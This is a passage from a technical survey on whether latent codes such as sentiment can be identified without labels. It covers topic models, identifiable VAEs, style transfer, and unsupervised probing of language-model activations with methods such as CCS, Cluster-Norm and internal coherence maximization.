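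Rahman and Wang (2016), in *Hidden Topic Sentiment Model*, observe that such models depend strongly on their sentiment words. They add the assumptions that all the words in a sentence share a topic and that a reviewer does not both praise and criticise the same feature. When the sentiment switches, the feature must therefore switch too. These assumptions exclude a code that changes value halfway through a complaint about a laptop's sound. But they treat the two sentiment values alike, so they cannot determine which one is positive.

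### Words that belong to one topic

Topic models have a further ambiguity because each document mixes several topics. For example, book reviews might mix a cookery topic, which gives "recipe" probability 0.4 and "chapter" 0.6, with a war topic, which gives "soldier" 0.4 and "chapter" 0.6. If every review is between 25% and 75% cookery, the same reviews could come from two blended topics, one giving "recipe" 0.3, "soldier" 0.1 and "chapter" 0.6, and the other giving "recipe" 0.1, "soldier" 0.3 and "chapter" 0.6. A review that was 75% cookery would then consist entirely of the first blend, with every word's probability unchanged.

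Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, removed this ambiguity by assuming that every topic has an anchor word, which has probability at least $p$ in that topic and zero in all the others. Their example is "soccer" for sports. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) states the condition using a table with a row for each word and a column for each topic, where an anchor word's row has exactly one nonzero entry. "Recipe" and "soldier" are anchors for the original topics, but the blended topics have no anchors because all three words appear in both.

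The algorithm finds the anchor words itself by looking at which other words each word tends to occur with. "Recipe" comes only from cookery and "soldier" only from war, while "chapter" comes from both, so its pattern of co-occurrence is an average of theirs. Anchor words are the ones whose patterns are not averages of other words' patterns. The algorithm then works out how much each remaining word belongs to each topic.

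Arora and colleagues prove that this recovers the topics from a manageable number of documents, even short ones, if the model did generate the text. The number required can grow with the sixth power of $1/p$, so halving the anchors' probability may multiply it by 64. The 2023 paper mentions weaker conditions that still permit recovery, but notes that many existing algorithms do not obviously extend to them.

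In the four-word reviews, the anchor assumption rules out the parity code, since every word occurs in both parity groups. It allows either the topic code or the sentiment code, because "novel" and "film" are anchors for topic, and "great" and "awful" are anchors for sentiment.

*Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) imposes anchor words as a constraint on the fitted model instead of assuming they exist in the text. The model then describes every other word as a combination of the anchors, so the anchors determine what each topic means. A researcher who chose "great" and "awful" as anchors would be specifying sentiment, much as they would by supplying a word list.

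### Arranging codes in a grid

A model with one code for topic and another for sentiment can arrange its word distributions in a grid, with topics as rows and sentiments as columns. *Factorial LDA* (Paul and Dredze, 2012) generalises this to any number of codes. Paul and Dredze note that, without further structure, such a grid is the same as LDA with more topics. A grid of 20 rows and 2 columns is then 40 separate topics, and nothing requires the two cells in a row to be related.

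In their prior, each row has a weight for every word, and so does each column. The prior for a cell adds the two weights and takes the exponential to keep the result positive. Cells in the same row or column therefore tend to share words. A second part of the prior lets the model drop combinations of row and column that the corpus hardly contains.

There are 24 ways to place the four kinds of review in a two-by-two grid. In eight of them, one direction is topic and the other is sentiment. In the other sixteen, one direction is parity, which puts praise for books in the same row or column as complaints about films, although these reviews have no words in common. The prior therefore favours the eight arrangements without parity. It favours them equally, because swapping rows with columns, or reversing the order of either, leaves the shared words unchanged. Choosing one of the eight requires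 three bits of outside information.

Paul and Dredze write that they "cannot say in advance what each factor will represent". They had noticed that a code with many values usually turned out to represent topic, so they gave the first code more values than the rest. For a corpus of articles from computational linguistics, linguistics, education and psychology, they gave the second code four values. The model never received any article's discipline, but the choice of four already reflected how they had assembled the corpus. The prior improved predictions on new documents, and people then named the rows and columns by reading their words.

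### Mixture priors and piecewise-linear decoders

For continuous codes, the ambiguities to remove are rotation and, if the decoder is unrestricted, more complex transformations. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) restricts both the prior and the decoder, and uses no labels or other side information.

Their prior is a mixture of an unknown number of Gaussians. Their decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the space of codes into regions and applies a linear formula plus a constant in each. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, compute functions of this kind. The decoder also must not fold the space of codes over on itself everywhere, as the function $|c|$ does by sending 2 and −2 to the same output.

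Under these conditions, the distribution of the data determines the distribution of the codes up to an affine transformation:

$$\hat c=Ac+b$$

Here $A$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. This excludes curved distortions, such as replacing one measurement by its percentile given another, but still allows rotation, stretching and any other linear mixing of the codes. Kivva and colleagues explain that no stronger result is possible without more assumptions, because an affine transformation of a Gaussian mixture is another Gaussian mixture, and the decoder can undo the transformation.

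Two further requirements rule out mixing. The coordinates must be independent within each component, and there must be a pair of components whose variance ratio is different for every coordinate. For example, sentiment might have twice the variance in component 2 that it has in component 1, while formality has three times the variance. The condition would fail if both variances doubled. With these requirements added, the codes are identifiable up to order, scale and shift.

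The result needs both the mixture prior and the restricted decoder. With an arbitrary decoder, any Gaussian mixture can produce the data, and with an arbitrary prior, any two piecewise-affine decoders that do not fold the space can produce the same data. To test stability, Kivva and colleagues trained one such model ten times on images of handwritten digits. Codes from different runs had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.94 after an affine adjustment but only about 0.7 without one, so individual coordinates were much less stable than the space as a whole.

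The theorem covers real-valued data, so it does not apply directly to text, which is a sequence of discrete tokens. Kivva and colleagues also caution that a piecewise-affine decoder may poorly describe the real process behind the data. Even if every condition holds, the mixture's clusters could correspond to topic, because nothing in the theorem ties them to sentiment.

### Two corpora with the same content

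A comparison between corpora can refer to sentiment, because a researcher can choose corpora that differ in it. Shen and colleagues assume that a style $y$ and a content $z$ jointly produce each sentence. One corpus has style $y_1$ and the other has $y_2$, but the content follows the same distribution in both. No sentence in one corpus has a known counterpart in the other. The aim is to find the joint distribution of counterparts, which have the same content in different styles:

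$$p(x_1,x_2\mid y_1,y_2)=\int p(z)\,p(x_1\mid y_1,z)\,p(x_2\mid y_2,z)\,dz$$

The corpora give only the separate distributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which may be compatible with several ways of pairing the sentences. In the four-word reviews, one corpus would contain the praise and the other the complaints, each half about books and half about films. One transfer rule changes only the opinion, while another also swaps books with films. Both turn the positive corpus into an exact copy of the negative one. If 60% of each corpus were about books, the second rule would be ruled out, because only 40% of the complaints it produced would be about books.

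Shen and colleagues state that recovery is possible only if any two different styles give different distributions of sentences. The evenly split corpora violate this condition if the model allows "negative, with books and films swapped" as a style, because that style and plain "negative" produce the same distribution of reviews.

In their continuous example, content is standard Gaussian, $z\sim N(0,I)$, and style transforms it as $x=Az+b$ plus noise. If $b=0$ and $A$ is a rotation, $x$ has the same distribution whatever the angle, so one cannot tell from the corpora how far one style is rotated from the other. They propose a more complex distribution of content to fix this, and state as a lemma that if $z$ is a mixture of at least two Gaussians, and two of the components have different covariance matrices, then any two different invertible affine styles give different distributions of $x$.

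### Why the lemma needs a further condition

The lemma as printed is false. Let half the content come from $N(0,I)$ and half from $N(0,2I)$. There are two components and their covariances differ, so the mixture meets every condition. But for any rotation $R$,

$$R\,I\,R^{\top}=I,\qquad R\,(2I)\,R^{\top}=2I$$

Both components are round and centred on the origin, one wider than the other, so rotation leaves each component and the mixture unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees and not rotating are therefore different styles that give the same distribution of $x$.

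The error is in the last step of the proof. Shen and colleagues correctly derive that the matrix relating two indistinguishable styles must preserve every component's covariance. They then assert that only the identity matrix can do this when two covariances differ, but in the example every rotation does. The theorem they base on the lemma requires "more than two different components", but adding $N(0,3I)$ to the example meets that requirement, and every rotation still preserves all the covariances.

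The lemma holds exactly when the mixture has no affine symmetry, meaning that no affine transformation except the identity leaves the distribution of $z$ unchanged. If two different styles give the same distribution of $x$, then applying one and undoing the other is a symmetry of $z$ other than the identity. Conversely, any such symmetry gives two different styles with the same distribution of $x$.

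One mixture that meets the condition has components $N\big((0,0),I\big)$ and $N\big((1,1),\mathrm{diag}(2,3)\big)$. Only rotations and reflections preserve the first component's covariance. The second component's variances are unequal, so the only rotations and reflections that preserve its covariance are sign changes in one or both coordinates, and any sign change would move its mean away from (1, 1). The two components cannot be swapped because one is more spread out than the other. Kivva and colleagues require the variance ratios between the components to be unequal across coordinates. Here they are 2 and 3, whereas $N(0,I)$ with $N(0,2I)$ fails the condition because both ratios are 2.

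The idea behind the lemma still holds after this correction. Lopsided content makes styles easier to tell apart, as the 60:40 split between books and films did. Shen and colleagues give a similar example, a cipher that replaces each word with another. Finding the key means matching the two corpora's tables of how often each word follows each other word. If the table has no symmetries, only one matching fits.

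### Matching populations of sentences

Shen and colleagues' system, which does not assume affine styles, uses an encoder to turn a sentence and its style into a content code, and a generator to turn a content code and a style into a sentence. The system must reconstruct each sentence in its own style and also produce a version in the other style. Training against a discriminator that learns to distinguish these versions from real sentences in the other corpus pushes the two populations to match.

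The cipher is the clearest test, because the right answer is known and both corpora have the same distribution of content. Shen and colleagues drew two separate sets of 200,000 review sentences and enciphered one. When every word was replaced, their system recovered the original sentences with a BLEU score of 57.4. A version that matched only the content codes scored 7.2, and a translation system trained on paired sentences scored 97.2. Comparing corpora can therefore recover much of a hidden correspondence without paired sentences.

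Sentiment was harder to transfer. In the human evaluation described earlier, the system succeeded on 41.5% of sentences and Hu and colleagues' model on 41.0%, a difference of only two or three sentences, since the judges assessed fewer than 500. In one failure, "i love the ladies here!" became "i hate the doctor here!" That sentence is plausible in the negative corpus, so matching populations does little to prevent it. The assumption of shared content is also doubtful for real reviews, since people may complain about different things than they praise.

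### An observed side variable

With more than two corpora, the differences between them can help separate several codes at once. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, developed this idea for any side variable $u$ observed with the data, such as the time of a recording. They trained a network to distinguish true pairs of data and side variable from pairs in which the side variable is random. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, applied the idea to VAEs by making the prior depend on $u$. For text, $u$ could be the corpus that a document came from.

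For example, suppose sentiment and formality are independent Gaussian codes, each with variance 1 in the first corpus. In the second, sentiment has variance 4 and formality still has variance 1. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees keeps them independent in the first corpus but gives them covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second. A prior that requires independence within every corpus therefore excludes the rotated pair.

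Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem has these main conditions:

- Within each value of $u$, the codes are independent, and each follows a distribution from a common family (such as the Gaussians) whose parameters may vary with $u$.
- Different codes never produce the same output, apart from noise, and the noise is independent of the codes.
- With $n$ codes and $k$ adjustable parameters for each, $u$ takes at least $nk+1$ values, and the parameters vary across these values in $nk$ independent ways.

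The codes are then identifiable up to a linear mixing of certain functions of them. Under a few smoothness conditions, and if more than the codes' means can vary, the mixing disappears too. Only the order of the codes and a separate transformation of each, which might stretch or bend its scale, remain undetermined.

The condition can require many corpora. Two Gaussian codes whose means and variances both vary need five corpora, and ten such codes need 21. Two corpora, as in sentiment transfer, satisfy the condition only for a single code with one varying parameter.

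Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that mixing remains if the codes are Gaussian and only their means change. In the example, if the second corpus had a higher average sentiment but the same variances, the rotated codes would be independent in both corpora. This is a problem for text, because a positive and a negative corpus differ mainly in their average sentiment. However, if the codes are already known up to a rotation and the corpora differ only in sentiment, the line joining the two corpora's average codes gives the sentiment direction.

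On artificial data with 40 values of $u$ and five codes, the model's codes had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three VAEs that did not use $u$ failed to recover them. The published paper extended the theorem to discrete data, such as text, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that recovery from discrete data is possible. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that both results hold only as the amount of data grows without bound, so they do not establish how many examples are enough.

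### Reviews from several domains

In reviews of different products, content and style depend on each other, which violates another of these conditions. For example, people praise food as "tasty" and films as "thrilling". Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, allow this dependence and let it vary between domains. They replace the requirement for many domains with an assumption about how much of the text each code influences.

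Yan and colleagues represent a sentence by the numbers in its word vectors, and assume that each style code affects fewer of these numbers than each content code does. Tense, for instance, mainly affects the verbs. They prove that if a model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, and has the fewest links from style to text of all the models that do so, its content codes contain all of the true content and none of the style. If the influences of content and style also do not completely overlap, the style codes contain all of the true style and no content.

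This excludes codes that mix content with style, but it identifies style only as a whole. If tense, formality and sentiment all have a limited reach, the theorem allows any reversible mixture of them inside the style code. The guarantee comes from the assumption about reach, and the theory does not use the separate domains, according to a footnote. The domains matter to the trained system, which has to handle the differences between them.

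Yan and colleagues tested that system on film, restaurant and product reviews and on a news corpus. The table shows sentiment transfer results on the restaurant reviews, with accuracy measured by a classifier. The last column combines accuracy and BLEU.

| Method | Accuracy | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' triangle model | 14.5 | 51.5 | 16.8 |
| Optimus, a large pretrained VAE | 13.6 | 69.8 | 21.2 |
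| Yan and colleagues | 34.3 | 50.1 | 26.3 |
| A model trained with sentiment labels | 82.0 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The system had the best combined score of the unsupervised methods, but it changed the sentiment of only about a third of the sentences. Human judges gave it 1.99 out of 5 for reversing sentiment and gave Optimus 1.41. The comparison with the triangle model should also be treated cautiously, because that model's accuracy was about 60% in Xu and colleagues' own test on restaurant reviews.

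Modelling the dependence between content and style made a visible difference. A version that treated them as independent reversed the sentiment more often (61.9% accuracy), but its BLEU was only 25.7. The triangle model turned "This guy is an awful actor" into "The guy is very flavorful", using a restaurant word for a film. Yan and colleagues' system produced "This guy is an amazing actor!"

### Whether the corpus is already a label

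Shen and colleagues built their two corpora from star ratings. Sentences from reviews with more than three stars went into the positive corpus, and sentences from reviews with fewer than three went into the negative one. Every training sentence therefore had a sentiment label, though a rough one, because a favourable review can contain neutral or critical sentences. The method does not use pairs of sentences with the same content.

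In a dataset of 350,000 positive and 250,000 negative sentences, knowing which corpus each sentence comes from provides about 0.98 bits per sentence, or almost 600,000 bits in total. The students who chose an eigenvector for Dasgupta and Ng supplied three bits. Many of the 600,000 bits are redundant, but they influence the model throughout training, whereas the students chose among groupings that the algorithm had already found.

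Corpora chosen to differ in one attribute may also differ in others. Suppose 80% of a positive corpus is about films but only half of the negative corpus is. Guessing "positive" for every film review and "negative" for the rest then identifies the corpus 65% of the time, without using any of the opinions in the reviews. A code trained to match the corpora may therefore include topic. Ordinary labels can have the same problem, but a researcher working with corpora has less chance to choose examples in which topic and sentiment vary separately.

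A side variable such as publication date involves no judgement about any text, so it is not a sentiment label in the usual sense. It can help to separate the codes if their distributions change over time, but someone must then work out which code is sentiment. The domains that Yan and colleagues used are similar, since knowing that a review is about a restaurant does not reveal whether it is favourable. To reverse a sentence's sentiment, they had to replace its style code with the average code of sentences "with the desired style", and choosing those sentences requires knowing their sentiment.

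## Looking for sentiment in a language model's activations without labels

An ordinary language model has no designated code, but one of the thousands of activations it computes, or some combination of them, may still track sentiment. Several groups have searched these activations for sentiment without using labels. Their best-known result seems at first to contradict the argument that a sentiment code cannot be singled out from raw text.

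### One unit out of 4,096

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character. At each step, the network summarises the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units.

They then ran IMDb film reviews through the network and recorded each unit's value at the end of each review. One unit separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3% of the test reviews correctly, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached only 92.9%. A strong earlier classifier trained on labelled reviews had scored 91.9%, and the best system of the time had scored 94.1%.

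The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues held it at 1, the network generated reviews like one beginning "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, the network generated complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some of these reviews also contained praise. They suggest the praise may reflect the corpus, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They print samples but did not count how often the sentiment was right or check what else changed, so it is unclear how reliably the unit controlled sentiment and whether it affected only sentiment.

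Locatello and colleagues' theorem only rules out a guarantee of success, so one success does not contradict it. Radford and colleagues leave open why this one occurred. They suggest that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review, and that the network's gates, which multiply each unit by its own number, may lead it to store an attribute in a single unit. Rotating the units would change what such a network computes, whereas the first weight matrix of a typical VAE decoder can undo a rotation. The gates could explain why an attribute is stored in one unit, but not why that attribute is sentiment.

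The choice of corpus probably explains that. Radford and colleagues picked Amazon reviews to learn a good representation of sentiment, and they write that a model trained on books could not be expected to preserve a review's exact sentiment. The network did less well on other material. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier using all its units improved by little more than one point as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold, and ended slightly behind a simple classifier based on short word sequences. On a test of how closely two image captions match in meaning, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.86 for an older model trained on books.

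The network learned to track sentiment without labels, but the researchers used labels to find the unit that tracked it. According to OpenAI's own account of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they noticed the unit while training a classifier on labelled data. They had added a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the classifier needed surprisingly few units. Picking one of 4,096 units and deciding which end of its range means positive sentiment takes 13 bits, compared with 7.3 bits for the 80 coordinates of Xu and colleagues' VAE.

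### A direction for sentiment

In newer language models, researchers usually look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction using short film reviews that differ only in an adjective and a verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated".

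They recorded the activations at 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and computed a direction in five ways. Two used no labels. One was the line joining the averages of two k-means clusters, and the other was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The other three used labels: a difference of means, a linear probe, and a direction trained so that swapping the activations' values along it between texts changes the model's output.

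In the table, cosine similarity is 100% for identical directions and 0% for perpendicular ones. The last two columns give the percentage of predictions that switched between positive and negative when the researchers replaced a text's value along the direction with the value from a text of opposite sentiment. The similarities come from GPT-2 and the switches from the larger Pythia-1.4B.

| Direction | Labels used | Similarity to difference of means | Switched, template reviews | Switched, real film reviews |
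|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | 83.1 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| First principal component | No | 94.6 | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Difference of means | Yes | 100 | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 99.1 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Trained to change the output | Yes | 86.9 | 100 | 53.5 |
| Random | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

Unlabelled methods such as K-means found nearly the same direction as the labelled ones, but the texts came from a template that made sentiment the largest source of variation. Tigges and colleagues had to know which words were positive to build the template, and they chose equal numbers of positive and negative words. In the embeddings of ordinary film reviews that Moghadasi measured, by contrast, sentiment accounted for less than 7% of the variance.

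The directions also track sentiment outside the template. Tigges and colleagues took words with extreme values on each direction from ordinary web text and asked GPT-4, a larger language model, to judge their sentiment. The k-means direction matched GPT-4's judgment for 78% of these words, and the linear probe's direction for 89%.

They also tested Pythia-2.8B on a set of film reviews that it had classified correctly. When they edited the activations at every word to remove the direction trained to change the output, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the trained direction only at the commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, so the model seems to store part of a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation that follows it.

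The unlabelled directions gave only weak control over the model's output on real reviews, but so did the difference of means and the linear probe, which use labels. The lack of labels is therefore not the main reason control was weak. One direction worked much better, and it was the only one trained on its effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues also caution that they may have found the main component of several narrower sentiment directions rather than a single universal one.

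### Giving each review both answers

A template is impractical for real reviews, but a researcher can make two copies of each review that differ only in a final word. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses such pairs. The researchers wanted to find out whether a language model represents the right answer to a question, even when its output is wrong or people cannot judge the answer. CCS applies to any question with two possible answers, including whether a review is positive.

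For a film review, one copy ends by stating that the sentiment is "positive" ($x^+$) and the other that it is "negative" ($x^-$). One of these statements is true and the other false. The most obvious difference between the copies is the final word itself, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "positive" copies from each "positive" copy, and do the same for the "negative" ones. They then train a probe to turn a copy's activations into a probability $p$ that its statement is true. For each pair, the loss is

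$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared bracket measures consistency and is zero when the probabilities of the opposite statements add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. It is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

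Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including two of review sentiment. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after correcting for their bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. A probe trained only on Amazon sentiment did about as well on the other tasks, so it relied on something more general than the vocabulary of reviews.

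The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "positive". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They describe how statements joined by "and" could in principle avoid this.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" argues that CCS works because truth has a logical structure that few other features share. But the first principal component of the differences between the two copies in each pair, which ignores this structure, was right 70.1% of the time. So most of the accuracy seems to come from the pairs, whose final words already name the attribute.

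### Any yes-or-no feature fits the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logical structure does not single out truth. Let $h$ be any rule that gives each review a 0 or a 1, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Consider a probe that outputs $h$ for the "positive" copy and $1-h$ for the "negative" one. Its loss is

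$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0+0$$

No probe can do better than zero, so a perfect score says nothing about how the probe groups the reviews.

Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for imperfect probes. If we take any probe and replace $p$ with $1-p$ for both copies of each review in any chosen set, the probe's answers for those reviews are reversed. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. With the right set, this can turn any grouping of the reviews into any other. The loss stays the same, provided that its confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The original term does not, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it. They compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem about disentangled codes.

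These theorems show that such probes exist, but training may never find them, and a probe that uses only a weighted sum of the activations may be unable to represent them. The even-letters probe, for example, cannot give the two copies of a review opposite answers from the review's letter count alone, because the count is the same in both. The activations would also need to contain the XOR of "even" and the final word, and there is little reason to expect a language model to compute that. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the problem matters in practice.

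### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained CCS, k-means and the first principal component from 50 random starts each. With ordinary prompts, all three classified sentiment well.

The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The word had nothing to do with the review, just as topic has nothing to do with opinion in the four-word corpus. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. K-means and the first principal component separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead. CCS gave mixed results, but many runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The runs differed only in their random start.

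Real datasets do not have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the next experiment used a more plausible distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert at judging film reviews and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and predicted the review's sentiment poorly.

The activations still contained the review's sentiment. A probe trained on labels could recover it, and a plot of the activations showed two large groups for Alice's opinions, each with smaller groups for the reviews. The methods that used no labels had found the division between the two large groups. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe found this way need not represent Alice's beliefs and may only detect whether the word attributed to Alice matches the final word of the prompt.

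In a subtler version, the prompt put no opinion next to the text but gave examples of a topic-identification task in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half the CCS runs then predicted Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. K-means and the first principal component mostly kept giving the right topic, so an inserted opinion is not always the most prominent feature.

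### Subtracting the distraction

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how a word such as "Banana" can mislead a method that compares two copies of a prompt. If the word only added a fixed amount to the activations of both copies, that amount would cancel. But networks often represent combinations of features as well, so "positive" followed by "Banana" may have its own direction. Subtracting a single average from all the "positive" copies does not remove such combinations.

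They also show why CCS tends to agree with the first principal component. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the values of the two copies along some direction, after the averages have gone. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathbb{E}[X^2]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

The squared terms are large when both copies lie far from zero, which lets a probe be confident. The last term raises the variance when the copies have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A direction with a low CCS loss is therefore likely to have high variance, whatever it represents.

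To fix this, they remove the distraction before searching. They average the activations of the two copies of each prompt and cluster the averages. With Banana and Shed, this should produce one cluster for each word. They then subtract the averages of the "positive" and "negative" copies within each cluster. The table shows the accuracy on film sentiment for Mistral-7B, another language model.

| Distraction | Method | One average for all prompts | Averages within clusters | Probe trained on labels |
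|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | First principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Clustering helped a lot with the random words, and it helped CCS with Alice. The 68% for the first principal component suggests that Alice was a weaker distraction here than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Clustering did not help when the prompt changed how well the model seemed to answer, for instance by introducing a careful professor. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from what it attributes to a character.

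The method also assumes that the clusters do not already separate the reviews by sentiment. If a cluster contained only favourable reviews, every "positive" copy in it would be true, so subtracting their average would remove the evidence of truth along with the effect of the final word. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the averaged activations containing no such information. It is not obvious that this holds for reviews, since both copies contain the same favourable or unfavourable text.

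Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested a related case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using solutions to school mathematics problems. When they trained probes on sets in which every solution was correct, CCS and the first principal component did much worse than when trained on balanced sets, as this reasoning predicts. But when every solution was incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced sets, which the researchers found surprising. Evidently, subtracting the averages does not always remove the information.

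### Labels from the model itself

Work since 2025 often goes under the name of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a pretrained model to perform a task well without giving it the right answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), the model labels a set of examples itself, and the researchers then train it on those labels. The method, called internal coherence maximization, searches for the labels $y_i$ of the examples $x_i$ that give the highest value of

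$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-I$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label given the others. $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I$. The search starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises $U$ and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it does not get stuck at a local maximum.

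The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on these labels. For comparison, it also gives the accuracy after training on external labels and the best result of a CCS probe.

| Task | Model's own labels | Outside labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

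The outside labels were the correct answers in the first two tasks and individual people's judgements in the third. The comparison with CCS is uneven because CCS uses a probe that leaves the language model unchanged, while the other methods retrain the model. Wen and colleagues also used their method to produce the training signal for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

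This method avoids a weakness of CCS because its labels are words the model already understands. Each example ends with a statement such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", followed by "True" or "False". The model's understanding of those words helps determine both how the examples are grouped and which label each group gets. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately.

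Predicting labels from one another would not be enough to choose the attribute, because in the four-word corpus this is as easy for topic labels as for sentiment labels. If the method did find sentiment there, it would be because the statement mentioned sentiment and the model knew what it meant. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about this family of methods. The search for coherent labels uses no supervision, but the paper calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised, with the pretrained model supplying the prior.

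Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun", so the rule was simple and the labels would have been easy to predict from one another. The method still did no better than guessing, because the question did not mention the sun and the model's concept of a good poem does not depend on it.

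But naming the attribute in the prompt is not always enough. Canavan and colleagues used statements by politicians and other public figures that had separate labels for political leaning and factual accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, all the methods except those that combined many principal components still agreed more with political leaning than with accuracy.

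One of the methods that failed was a probe trained with correct labels on an easier task, which was to compare the sizes of two numbers. It did not track factual accuracy in political statements. With online comments, every method but one tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the question in the prompt was about explicitness. The exception was a method that repeatedly feeds the model's answers back to it as examples.

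Canavan and colleagues also varied how noticeable a distraction was. Each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to pick the correct one. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Clustering the activations first, as Laurito and colleagues proposed, did not appreciably improve results when the prompt mentioned the professor.

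They tested the method of feeding answers back rather than internal coherence maximization itself. Feeding answers back takes less compute and had been about as accurate in other experiments. Their results are therefore a warning about Wen and colleagues' method, but they do not measure how well it would work with the same distractions.

### When the search finds sentiment

Farquhar and colleagues' Banana experiment comes close to isolating why unlabelled search finds sentiment. The reviews, the language model and the search methods stayed the same, but adding one word made the methods find something other than sentiment. Unlabelled search finds sentiment when the data make it the most prominent difference the method can detect.

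The same experiment on other material supports this. When the task was to choose a text's topic, k-means and the first principal component found the right topic in Chinchilla's activations despite the added words, because the topic choice accounted for more of the variation. In the older T5 model, the unlabelled methods were near chance, although a labelled probe could identify the topic from the same activations. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the methods picked up Alice's opinion only when she repeated it several times.

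Even the phrasing of a prompt can change which difference comes first. Farquhar and colleagues took a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions and added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. The instruction raised the accuracy of the unlabelled methods on Chinchilla, although the questions and their correct answers had not changed. The methods give no way to know in advance which wording is best.

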